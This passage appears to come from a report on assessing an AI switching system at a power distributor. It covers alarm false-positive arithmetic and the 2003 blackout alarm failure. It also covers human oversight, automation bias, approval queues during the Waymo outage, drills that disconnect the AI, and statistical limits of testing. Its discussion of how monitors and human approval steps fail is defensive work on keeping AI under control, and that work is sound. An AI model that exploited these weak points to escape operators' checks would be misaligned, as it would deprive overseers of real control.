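CISA and its partners rightly tell operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones. In their fictional generator plan, erroneous alarms should be rare and actionable, come with context and avoid tiring operators, but the plan sets no figure. Forty false alarms in 2,000 might pass as rare, even though only one alarm in 22 is real.

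A second check can help if it uses different information, such as crews' confirmations of where they are working. Suppose it catches 90% of hazards, wrongly flags 5% of safe plans, and makes errors that are independent of the monitor's.

| Arrangement | Alarms a year | Share that are real | Hazards missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 42 | 4.5% | 0.10 |
| Alarm only if both flag the plan | 3.7 | 46% | 0.29 |
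| Alarm if either flags the plan | 140 | 1.4% | 0.01 |

Requiring the monitor and the second check to agree makes an alarm worth an urgent response, but the distributor then misses a hazard about every three and a half years instead of every ten. A better arrangement is to hold every plan the monitor flags, sound the urgent alarm only if the second check agrees, and have an engineer review the other held plans before release. A false hold that delays 1,000 customers by four minutes costs about $1,300, so forty a year would cost about $53,000, and more if reviews take longer.

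The benefit also depends on the monitor and the second check making independent errors. If an out-of-date network map causes 20 of the monitor's false alarms, half the total, and the second check uses the same map, the second check will repeat all 20. There will then be about 23 urgent alarms a year, and fewer than 8% of them will be real.

### The alarms that stopped in 2003

On 14 August 2003 a blackout left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. No AI was involved, but a monitoring failure that any control room could repeat contributed to the blackout. The official account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*.

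At about 14:14 Eastern Daylight Time, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stalled while processing an event. The rest of the control system kept collecting valid readings, and operators could have searched through the screens by hand. But the system had no alarm for the failure of its own alarm software, so they assumed that the grid was fine and didn't know they needed to search.

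| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | Last valid alarm arrives; the alarm software fails soon after |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility, AEP, phones about a line that tripped and reconnected; FirstEnergy has no alarm or log of it |
| 14:41 | The main server running the alarms fails, and its programs move to a backup |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too |
| 15:05 | The first of three major FirstEnergy lines touches a tree and trips |
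| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:32 | The second line trips |
| 15:41 | The third line trips and stays out |
| 15:42 | A control-room operator tells IT staff that the alarms aren't working |

That message reached the IT staff 88 minutes after the last valid alarm. The backup server didn't help because the stalled program moved to it intact. The restart at 15:08 looked successful because diagnostics confirmed that all the expected processes were running. But the alarm program still produced no alarms, and the IT staff didn't check with the control room.

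The IT staff received an automatic page for each server failure but didn't tell the operators, so the warnings reached only people who couldn't see what the failures meant for the grid. Meanwhile, the paper charts in the control room kept scrolling, but the pens drew flat lines because they were repeating the last valid measurement. The Task Force found no sign that any operator noticed or reported this.

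Operators also got independent information from calls by AEP, a nuclear plant and the regional coordinator, MISO. The operator who took AEP's call about the 14:27 trip dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant because nothing on his own system supported it. MISO received breaker alarms from FirstEnergy's area but missed them. Its staff couldn't click on an alarm to see which line the breaker belonged to and had to look it up.

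The software fault was only part of the cause. The trees had also grown too tall, and FirstEnergy hadn't studied what losing another line would do. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the North American reliability organisation NERC, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation and attributes the blackout to decisions by people and organisations. For an assessor, this means asking both how often the alarm processor fails and who would notice when it does.

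### Reconstructing what the AI did

FirstEnergy's investigators could compare phone transcripts, server records and relay data. Many utilities might find it harder to explain an AI's decision. On 22 October, Wilden (2026) reported in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". The article's summary attributes this statement to "one expert", whom it doesn't name. The statement is an opinion and isn't based on a count of utilities.

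Robert M. Lee, chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos, made a similar point a month earlier in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026). He writes that too many organisations can't determine afterwards what happened in an incident, and he expects AI to make this worse. He reports that companies with comprehensive monitoring of operational technology detected and contained ransomware in 5 days on average, against 42 across the industry. Dragos sells such monitoring, and companies that buy it may also have better staff and bigger budgets.

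Surveys support the concern only indirectly. The SANS and Geller figures show that many organisations don't know what their AI can write to or what its accounts are doing. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports a Takepoint Research survey, sponsored by the security vendors Nozomi and BlastWave, in which only 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped and reviewed which AI-driven decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operations. An organisation without such a map probably hasn't logged all those decisions, but none of these surveys asked anyone to reconstruct one, so the claim about "most utilities" is plausible but unproven.

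An assessor can answer this question for a single distributor in an afternoon. The assessor picks a switching recommendation from three months ago and asks for the readings, network map and model version in use at that moment, the AI's output, the approver's name, and a measurement showing that the switch moved. The assessor then runs the stored model on the stored inputs. A conventional model should give the same answer, but a language model may not, because of its built-in randomness, so the log has to include the original output.

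A complete record may still not show why the AI acted as it did. *AI Reg Lab* (2026), from Britain's energy regulator Ofgem, treats explainability as an operational requirement and says engineers need a clear rationale, confidence levels and information on uncertainty. CISA and its partners consider it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI are adequate for operational technology. Where they aren't, the distributor can still establish what the AI read and did, which is usually enough to tell whether the sensor or the model was at fault.

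### Judging the monitor

**Detection delay** runs from the start of the failure until a person who can act knows about it. In the transformer example, decision, transfer and stabilisation take 13 of the 20 minutes, which leaves less than 7 for detection. The distributor should measure the delay separately for each of the five kinds of failure and look at the slowest cases, because quick detection of dead sensors can hide very slow detection of false data. Old figures may also understate the delay. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports an industrial security survey in which incidents had risen 1.7 times and detection had slowed.

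Missed hazards are hard to count because they raise no alarm. If the system makes two hazardous recommendations a year, ordinary operation provides little evidence of whether the monitor catches 95% or 60% of them, so engineers have to plant hazardous plans in a test copy of the system and review a sample of the real plans that the monitor cleared.

An assessment should give the number of **false alarms** per shift and the share of alarms that turn out to be real. Control room operators can learn almost nothing from a false-alarm rate of 2% unless they also know how many recommendations it applies to.

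FirstEnergy's system could not **detect its own failure**. The 15:08 restart showed that checking whether the program is running isn't enough. The distributor can send a harmless test event through the whole chain at regular intervals, and have a separate device sound in the control room if the expected alarm doesn't appear. With a test every five minutes, FirstEnergy's operators could have learned of the fault by about 14:20, some 45 minutes before the first of the three lines tripped. The interval has to suit the equipment, though. If the distributor tests its monitor only every half hour, the monitor could be down for the entire 20 minutes the transformer takes to overheat.

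## Assessing whether operators can oversee the system and take over

A timely alarm helps only if the operator who receives it can act on it. A distributor can easily make its AI wait for an operator's approval before it closes a switch. To protect anyone, the operator also needs the right information, enough time, competence, authority, and an action that works, none of which a formal approval step guarantees.

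| What the operator needs | An approval step that lacks it (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Information | The screen shows the plan and a confidence of 97%, but not where the crews are |
| Time | The plan runs unless she objects within 30 seconds, and checking it takes three minutes |
| Competence | She has approved plans for two years but hasn't drawn one up since the AI arrived |
| Authority | Her manager's monthly report counts each rejected plan as a delay she caused |
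| An action that works | She clicks "reject" after the AI has already sent the first three commands |

An auditor who checks only that every plan lists a name and a time would miss most of these gaps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists similar conditions, none of which a vendor can supply. Overseers must know that they may override the system, their training should include cases where the AI is known to be wrong, and an override should not hurt their careers when managers measure throughput.

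Documentation often leaves unclear when someone can stop an AI agent. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a person in the loop has no meaningful control if she gets the wrong evidence or arrives after the change. Of the 63 public papers and documents about AI agents they examined, 37 clearly showed monitoring records, but only 6 made clear when someone could stop the agent, and only 2 made clear how to recover. Some products may have controls that their public documents omit, so a buyer has to ask about them.

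Poor design can lead an operator to use a working control by mistake. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated chemical plant where the "Close" and "Emergency Shutdown" buttons were both blue. One participant shut down the plant while trying to close a window.

### Bainbridge's ironies

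In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why operators' competence is hard to preserve. Designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable. But they can automate only what they know how to specify, so operators keep the tasks that were too difficult to automate. They also have to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge argued that people are bad at both monitoring an automated system and taking over from it. They can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use, and a sense of what the process has been doing, which operators get by controlling it. Operators who have only been watching must first work out what is going on. They also take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more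 skill than usual despite having had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to intervene, may require the most spending on training.

She added that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience. A distributor that installs its AI this year is in the same position. Its first operators will probably oversee the AI well, but that is poor evidence that their replacements will.

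*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) notes that Bainbridge used power grids as an introductory example, and recommends looking for similar pitfalls in AI assistants. Bainbridge's argument is compatible with automation improving a service overall. Customers may benefit if the AI handles nearly every fault better than people did, even though operators handle the remaining faults less well.

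### Experiments in control rooms

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, tested 48 people, mostly students, on three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. About half had an AI adviser that diagnosed the fault and recommended what to do. On average, they reacted 61% faster than the others to the first fault and 76% faster to the second. On the third and most complex fault, the difference was not statistically significant.

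During each fault, the researchers also asked participants what was happening and what they expected next. People with the AI scored lower on these questions, but the two groups' ratings of their own awareness afterwards did not differ significantly. If this holds for real operators, those using AI could understand less of what is happening without noticing, and a staff survey wouldn't reveal it.

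*Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) analysed physiological measurements from 41 participants. Participants with the AI had smaller pupils, a sign of lower mental load, but heart rate, skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly. A lower load is welcome in a storm, but it may also mean that the operator is thinking less about the plant.

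The wider experiment had 92 participants in four set-ups, one of which included the AI. Several people didn't immediately notice its suggestions, and some skipped crucial steps. Many preferred the written procedures on the screen and turned to the AI only when time was short. Those who followed both sometimes thought they conflicted and stopped using the AI. In one scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but Amazu and colleagues report that none did so exclusively, because other alarms kept going off. Most participants were students with an hour's training, so experienced operators might do better.

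Real grid operators have also tested an AI assistant, though under easier conditions. TenneT runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany. Its GridOptions tool recommends ways to relieve overloaded lines over the next 24 hours. It shows several options, with evidence for and against each, and the operator decides. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested it with all eight senior operators who use it. They scored 90 out of 100 on a set of tasks and 69 on a measure of trust. The AI never gave poor advice during the test, so the result shows that operators can use the tool but not whether they would catch its mistakes.

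*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026), which draws on two further sessions in TenneT's control room, found that time pressure rises and uncertainty falls as an event approaches. An operator who reviews a plan the day before has time to think but only a rough forecast, whereas shortly before the event she has a good forecast but little time. Approving a plan early can therefore ease the time pressure, but a person or a system has to check it again before it runs.

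### When the advice is wrong

Operators can follow bad advice (an error of commission) or miss a problem that the AI didn't flag (an error of omission). Researchers call both automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that measured errors of commission. In the study, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

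| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. These percentages don't transfer to a control room, because the researchers made up the suggestions and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate. An AI that errs once in a thousand plans gives operators far less reason to stay suspicious, so real oversight could be better or worse.

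People don't always defer to AI. In an experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials, and West Point cadets did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. At the distributor, rejecting a good plan leaves customers without power for longer, and an operator who rejected every plan would make the AI useless, even though she would never approve a dangerous one. An assessor should therefore count both wrong approvals and wrong rejections.

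The design of the approval screen affects how many of the system's mistakes operators correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions on an annotation task. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and when they had a favourable view of AI. If accepting a switching plan takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a form, operators save time by agreeing, so the distributor should make both choices take about the same effort.

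Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Explanations help when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can otherwise make people rely on it more. A map showing the crews next to the switches the AI wants to close makes checking easy, while three fluent paragraphs about why the plan is safe probably don't. Deciding first takes longer, so the distributor might require it only for a random sample of plans and for those hardest to reverse.

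### Losing the skill

Automation bias can affect an operator on her first day with the AI, whereas skill loss takes time and is harder to study. The best-known recent measurement comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied colonoscopies at four centres in Poland where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths called adenomas. Across 1,443 examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

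The doctors were experienced, so the study gives a distributor reason to doubt that long-serving staff are immune to losing skill. But it was observational, and something other than lost skill, such as a change in the patients or the workload, could explain part of the fall. The six-point drop also isn't a usable estimate for switching, because looking for growths on a screen is a visual search, while planning a restoration requires reasoning about a network. A doctor may do that search several times a day, but serious faults come in bursts, and an operator might go months without planning a restoration unaided, which could make the loss larger.

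*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues, without data, that routine work trains pathologists to notice when the AI is wrong, so handing over routine cases may also weaken their oversight of difficult ones. An operator who stops planning simple switching could likewise become slower at taking over and worse at deciding what to approve.

### Forty plans an hour

Even a skilled and sceptical operator can run out of time. Suppose she can review 20 actions an hour, or one every three minutes. On a normal day the AI proposes six an hour, which take her 18 minutes to review. If a storm raises the number to 40, she can review only half of them.

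growth of the queue = 40 − 20 = 20 actions an hour

queue after three hours = 3 × 20 = 60 actions

wait for a new action = 60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours

If a proposal would reconnect 1,000 customers, a three-hour wait for the operator's review adds 3,000 customer-hours of outage. That costs $60,000 at the illustrative $20 per customer-hour, compared with about $1,300 for a four-minute wait. The network has also changed by the time she reaches the proposal, so it may no longer be safe. When the storm ends, proposals drop back to six an hour and she clears 20, so the backlog shrinks by 14 an hour and takes over four hours to disappear.

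The operator can miss a critical deadline long before the third hour. In the transformer example, the control room had less than 10 minutes to decide, including all the spare time. If that decision is behind two others in the queue, she finishes it after nine minutes, but if it is behind three, she finishes after 12 and the transformer is damaged. At this rate, the storm puts three actions in the queue within nine minutes.

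The queue might also never form, because the operator can handle 40 reviews an hour if she cuts each one to 90 seconds. A manager would see a control room coping well, although the operator may have stopped checking where the crews are. An assessor should look at the review times during the last storm as well as the length of the queue.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

This may have happened in San Francisco, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections with dark traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation spiked, and the resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion.

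Independent reporting supports much of this and shows how serious the delays were. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) cites company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports more than 1,500 confused cars, but Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, that just over 800 had entered the blackout area. KQED's figure therefore probably counts stops, and some cars stopped more than once. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

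Waymo had about 70 remote assistants for some 3,000 vehicles. KQED reports that 70 were employed, while CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that 70 were on duty at any time. Either could be enough on a normal day. If each car needed help 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 30 would need it at any moment, and 70 assistants on duty would almost never all be busy. If a blackout raised the share to 10% for 800 cars, 80 of them would need help at once, along with about 22 of the other 2,200. These percentages are invented, but they show how staffing that is more than enough on average can fall short when one event affects many machines.

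A city dispatcher also spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, and Waymo blamed the slow answers on the same surge in requests. A state law that took effect in July 2026 requires an answer within 30 seconds. The equivalent at the distributor would be a control room so busy approving plans that a line crew can't get through by phone to say it is still working on a line.

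Waymo was slow to reduce the demand. It told reporters at 4 p.m. that it was still serving the city. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted its chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine, and the company paused service at 6 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

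The backlog may not explain every stoppage. CBS News reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed, in which case extra assistants wouldn't have helped. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, adds a third possibility, which he labels speculation: poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can lengthen delays beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. Waymo hasn't said how many requests it received or how long they waited, and at a city hearing it declined to give the ratio of assistants to cars. The case is good evidence that a surge of requests can overwhelm the people answering them, but nobody outside the company can calculate how many more people it needed.

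### Five remedies and how they fail

The distributor can reduce the number of reviews, make each one quicker, add reviewers, or keep its operators ready to work without the AI. The table gives illustrative figures for the storm with 40 proposals an hour.

| Remedy | Effect in the storm | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer approvals | 24 routine actions run without review, leaving 16 an hour | Nobody sees a mistake in the 24 beforehand | An action that seemed routine is dangerous on a damaged network |
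| Approval by exception | A separate check holds 10 an hour for review | Building and maintaining the check | The storm makes it hold far more |
| AI-assisted review | A second model halves review time, so one operator handles 40 | Another AI to buy, test and monitor | Both models use the same bad data |
| Extra staff | Two operators handle 40 an hour between them | About five more people to fill one seat day and night | They arrive late, or approve plans that conflict |
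| Regular manual operation | No shorter queue, but a better takeover | Some of the AI's benefit on practice days | Staff practise only in good weather |

Removing approvals is the cheapest remedy, and the distributor should choose which to remove based on the consequences of the actions they cover. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant prompts produce habit, fatigue and superficial consent, and want checkpoints before consequential changes that are hard to reverse. The distributor could therefore stop requiring approval to open switches before it stops requiring approval to close them.

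Approval by exception, where the operator reviews only the plans that a check holds, can overload her in a storm. If the check holds a quarter of the plans in normal weather, she sees one or two an hour. But a storm brings broken sensors and unusual switch positions, which trigger the check. If it holds 70% of 40 plans an hour, she receives 28, eight more than she can review. Waymo's cars also requested human confirmation only occasionally until a power cut increased the number of requests. The company has since given the cars more information about power cuts so that they send fewer requests, which reduces the load but also removes some human checks.

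A second AI is probably safest when used to gather the crew locations, line loadings and recent alarms that a reviewer would otherwise look up. If it also recommends approval, the operator could defer to it as well as to the first AI. Shi and DiFranzo warn about systems in which the same AI acts, explains its actions and validates them. The second AI should at least use separate data, and its summary should link to the original readings.

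Extra people help only if they divide the work. *Check the box!* describes a flight-simulator study in which crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals, so two operators who both look at every plan may add little protection. In the same study, people did better when someone had told them about the bias and encouraged them to verify the system, which costs far less than another shift. Keeping a second operator on call is cheaper than staffing a permanent seat, but the storm may have blocked the roads. Even if the operator arrives within an hour, 20 plans will be waiting by then, and two people reviewing 40 an hour between them will only stop the queue from growing. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should make sure companies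 have backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure.

Manual operation is the only one of the five that addresses Bainbridge's problem directly. If the distributor's operators switched by hand one day a month, it would lose about 12/365 of the 150,000 customer-hours the AI saves each year compared with no change, or roughly 5,000 customer-hours ($100,000). Managers will be tempted to schedule the practice on quiet days, when it costs less but operators also learn less from it. Simulation training, which Sharma and Pursiainen also want, can fill part of the gap.

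Even with all of these, the queue needs a limit. For actions like the one on the transformer, the distributor could allow at most two other requests ahead of a new one. When the limit is reached, urgent decisions go to the front, the AI stops adding routine plans, and the old rule-based automation handles the routine work it can. The software should apply the limit automatically, because an operator with 40 plans on her screen is unlikely to count them.

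## Testing, drills and the limits of test evidence

A queue limit that seems sensible when it is designed may still fail in a real storm, so the distributor has to test the AI, the fallback and the operators together, starting where mistakes do no harm. CISA and its partners recommend beginning with simple tests that engineers can repeat quickly on equipment built for testing. More realistic tests follow, including hardware-in-the-loop tests, which connect real controllers to a simulated network. The AI should go into production only after these tests. The table applies this order to the restoration AI.

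| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show | What should stop progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical replay: the AI receives data from past faults | Whether it locates known faults better than the rules do | What would have followed from a different switching plan | No gain over the rules, or a dangerous plan |
| Simulation: a model of the network responds to the AI | The results of its choices, including in storms that never happened | Anything the model leaves out, such as a jammed switch | An unsafe state that the safeguards miss |
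| Hardware in the loop | Delays, data errors, and what equipment does when the AI stops | How the whole network or a tired operator behaves | A late command, or equipment left in a bad position |
| Shadow mode | Performance with real sensors and real gaps in the data | The effects of its plans, since nobody carries them out | Results much worse than in replay |
| Limited live use: a few lines in mild weather | Minutes saved, and whether staff can take over | Storms and rare failures | A dangerous command that reaches a switch, or a failed takeover |
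| Wider use | Less common faults, and clashes between districts | Very rare failures | The same events, or a gain that disappears |

The distributor should write the last column before the tests begin, because people who have spent a year on a project can usually find a reason to discount a bad result. For replay, it should use faults that occurred after the AI's training data ends, since the AI may have learned the answers to earlier ones.

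Engineers test both to find faults and to estimate how often a system fails. Hand-picked hard cases are good for finding faults, but they don't give a failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that a statistical claim needs tests drawn at random from the conditions the system will meet in service, and a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the vendor fixes each failure and reruns the same cases, the AI will eventually pass them all, and the distributor will need new cases.

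### Removing the AI during a storm

The most informative drill disconnects the AI when the control room is relying on it most. The distributor can run it on a training simulator with a full shift team that expects an ordinary storm exercise. Forty faults occur within an hour, and a transformer is carrying extra load that it can bear for 20 minutes. The instructor disconnects the AI after step seven of a twelve-step switching plan. The screen keeps showing the last plan with no error message, because a frozen display is harder to notice than a blank one. The team has to notice that the AI has stopped, find out which steps it completed, start the rule-based automation and reduce the transformer's load.

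| Measure | How to take it | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the disconnection until someone who can act knows about it | Asking the team afterwards instead of using recordings |
| Time to transfer | From the decision until the fallback carries out a correct command | Stopping the clock when the screen says the AI is off |
| Service lost | Extra customer-minutes compared with the same storm with the AI running | Having no comparison run |
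| Errors | Wrong switches, skipped checks and wrong messages to crews | Leaving out errors that a colleague caught |
| Success rate | Share of drills in which the network was stable before the time to harm | Leaving out drills that the instructor had to abandon |

Three variations test other weaknesses. To simulate corrupted data, the instructor gradually lowers one current reading until a loaded line appears to be at half capacity. The team passes if an independent measurement exposes the error before anyone adds load to the line. To simulate a lost supplier connection, the instructor cuts the link to the vendor, including the login service, and staff must still be able to start the fallback. To simulate a failed monitor, the instructor stops the alarm software while the other screens keep updating, as happened in Ohio in 2003, and the AI then proposes a dangerous plan. The team passes if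 a separate device reports the alarm failure or the operator catches the plan.

TV Tech's *The Broadcast Fault Drill That Keeps New Engineers Ready to Go Live* suggests a similar exercise for television engineers. An AI-written summary confidently attributes a fault to a clock failure and recommends restarting network equipment, but the monitoring evidence doesn't support that diagnosis. The trainee has to find an observation that distinguishes between the possible explanations. The article recommends a 40-minute exercise that can't affect a live broadcast. It reports no results, but the design would suit a control room well.

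Real exercises show what operators can manage, and can expose dependencies that nobody put on a diagram. On 1 April 2026 a US Army base in South Korea cut power to selected buildings for up to eight hours, according to DVIDS's *No power, no problem*. Backup generators had to start, and some staff had to move elsewhere to keep working. But the organisers spent weeks preparing and exempted housing and childcare. They also didn't grade the exercise, so it gives no success rate.

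For NATO's 2026 Locked Shields exercise, the SANS Institute prepared a working power-generation system with nearly 70 physical control devices, which 16 teams would defend against live cyberattacks. Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise* reports that teams would see their decisions slow turbines and open breakers. The exercise resembles hardware-in-the-loop testing with people added, and few utilities could afford to run one like it alone.

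GridEx, a North American exercise held every two years, involves far more organisations. SecurityWeek reports that at least 250 took part in 2023 and that participation rose by nearly 50% in November 2025. The 2025 exercise tested emergency plans against simulated cyber and physical threats. The published accounts of these three exercises don't mention removing an AI, so a distributor that wants such a drill will probably have to design its own.

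### The rule of three

A distributor that has seen no failures will want to know how much that proves. Suppose the AI has run for n independent system-years (one installation running for one year) without a dangerous failure. If the probability of failure in any year is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make the record only 5% likely:

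(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication. The approximation works well when n is above 30. The table uses the exact formula.

| Years or drills without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
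|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

To show that the AI fails dangerously in fewer than 1% of years, the distributor therefore needs about 300 failure-free system-years. One dangerous failure in that time raises the total needed to about 474. Even a system with a true failure rate of 0.5% a year, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 system-years without a failure.

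The same arithmetic applies to rollback drills. Thirty successes in a row are compatible with a procedure that fails almost one time in ten. Thirty drills can also take a long time to complete. Graham notes in *GridEx VIII new tools more players and options for every sized utility* that one American grid security standard requires utilities to test their incident response plans at least every 15 months, and another every 36 months. At one drill every 15 months, 30 drills would take more than 37 years. Five shift teams that each practised four times a year would complete them in 18 months.

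An upper bound on the chance of failure is higher than the best estimate. With no earlier knowledge, a common Bayesian formula puts the chance of failure on the next drill at 1/(n + 2) after n successes and no failures, or about 3% after 30 successes. If the distributor used the 9.5% upper bound to calculate its expected losses, it would count about three times as many failures. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can lead to poor decisions later. For example, they could make a new fallback with few drills look worse than an old one that is less reliable.

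It also matters whether the observations are independent. Three hundred substations running the same AI for a year provide 300 system-years on paper. But if they all had the same mild summer, they provide almost no evidence about heatwaves. Because they run the same AI, one software error could also make them all fail on the same hot afternoon.

### Two arguments from 1993

Engineers faced the limits of testing long before AI. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered aircraft software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights, or about once every 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years.

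Testing would still take too long if programmers fixed faults as they found them. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend in test data from a real program. The program's probability of failure per input had fallen from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed the first six faults. To reach the target, they would have to remove 23 faults, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

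Testing also cannot easily show that running several versions of a program will protect against errors in any one of them. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Joint failures would be harder to detect in better software. Two versions that fail together once in 10 million hours would probably not do so in a century of testing, and the testers might wrongly conclude that their errors were independent.

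Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record predicts. For an observer who starts with no other information:

chance of running a further t hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

Here t₀ is the number of failure-free hours so far. After 1,000 such hours, the chance of another 1,000 without failure is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. Higher confidence requires other evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini found that a good development process or the track record of similar products usually adds little.

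They also found that fixing faults brings diminishing returns. In one command-and-control system, total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

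The distributor's target is much easier than an aircraft's. A 1% chance of failure in a year is about one failure in a million hours, over 10,000 times the rate allowed for Butler and Finelli's aircraft software. So their conclusion that testing is hopeless doesn't automatically apply. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, object to readers who credit them with a fixed numerical limit. They say the limit depends on the system and the evidence engineers can collect. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. The distributor's difficulty is finding a substitute for 300 years of live operation.

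### Substitutes for 300 years

Simulation looks like the obvious way to speed up testing. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that act rarely but that engineers can test quickly. Aircraft controls process at least ten inputs a second, so a test can hardly run faster than real time. But the restoration AI makes only 2,000 recommendations a year, so a simulator running one a second could get through 300 years' worth, or 600,000, in a week.

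A week of simulation can therefore provide enough tests to meet the statistical requirement, but Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that this leaves doubt about the test equipment and whatever decides which answers are right. Nobody can read 600,000 switching plans, so a program has to judge them, and it may use the same faulty network map as the AI. If the simulator doesn't include jammed switches, the distributor still has no evidence of how the AI would handle them.

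Pooled experience from other utilities avoids the simulator's omissions. A hundred distributors running the same product for three years would supply 300 system-years of evidence, if they ran the same version in similar conditions and reported every failure. Full reporting may be the hardest of these to achieve, since a utility has little reason to tell a vendor's other customers about an embarrassing mistake. Littlewood and Strigini also warned that software can be much less reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to predict the difference, so a product's record on flat farmland might be a poor guide to its reliability in the mountains.

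Aviation makes better use of its experience because authorities investigate incidents and engineers start with strong reasons to trust the design. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if careful analysis has made engineers 95% confident that a system contains no faults, then n hours without failure justify expecting about 10n more. An operator can begin with a few installations and use each year's record to justify the next year's operation, although early adopters bear more of the risk, as the safety specialist Philip Koopman points out. But the 95% confidence has to come from understanding how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. Without that understanding, the distributor can't apply the tenfold estimate to the AI itself.

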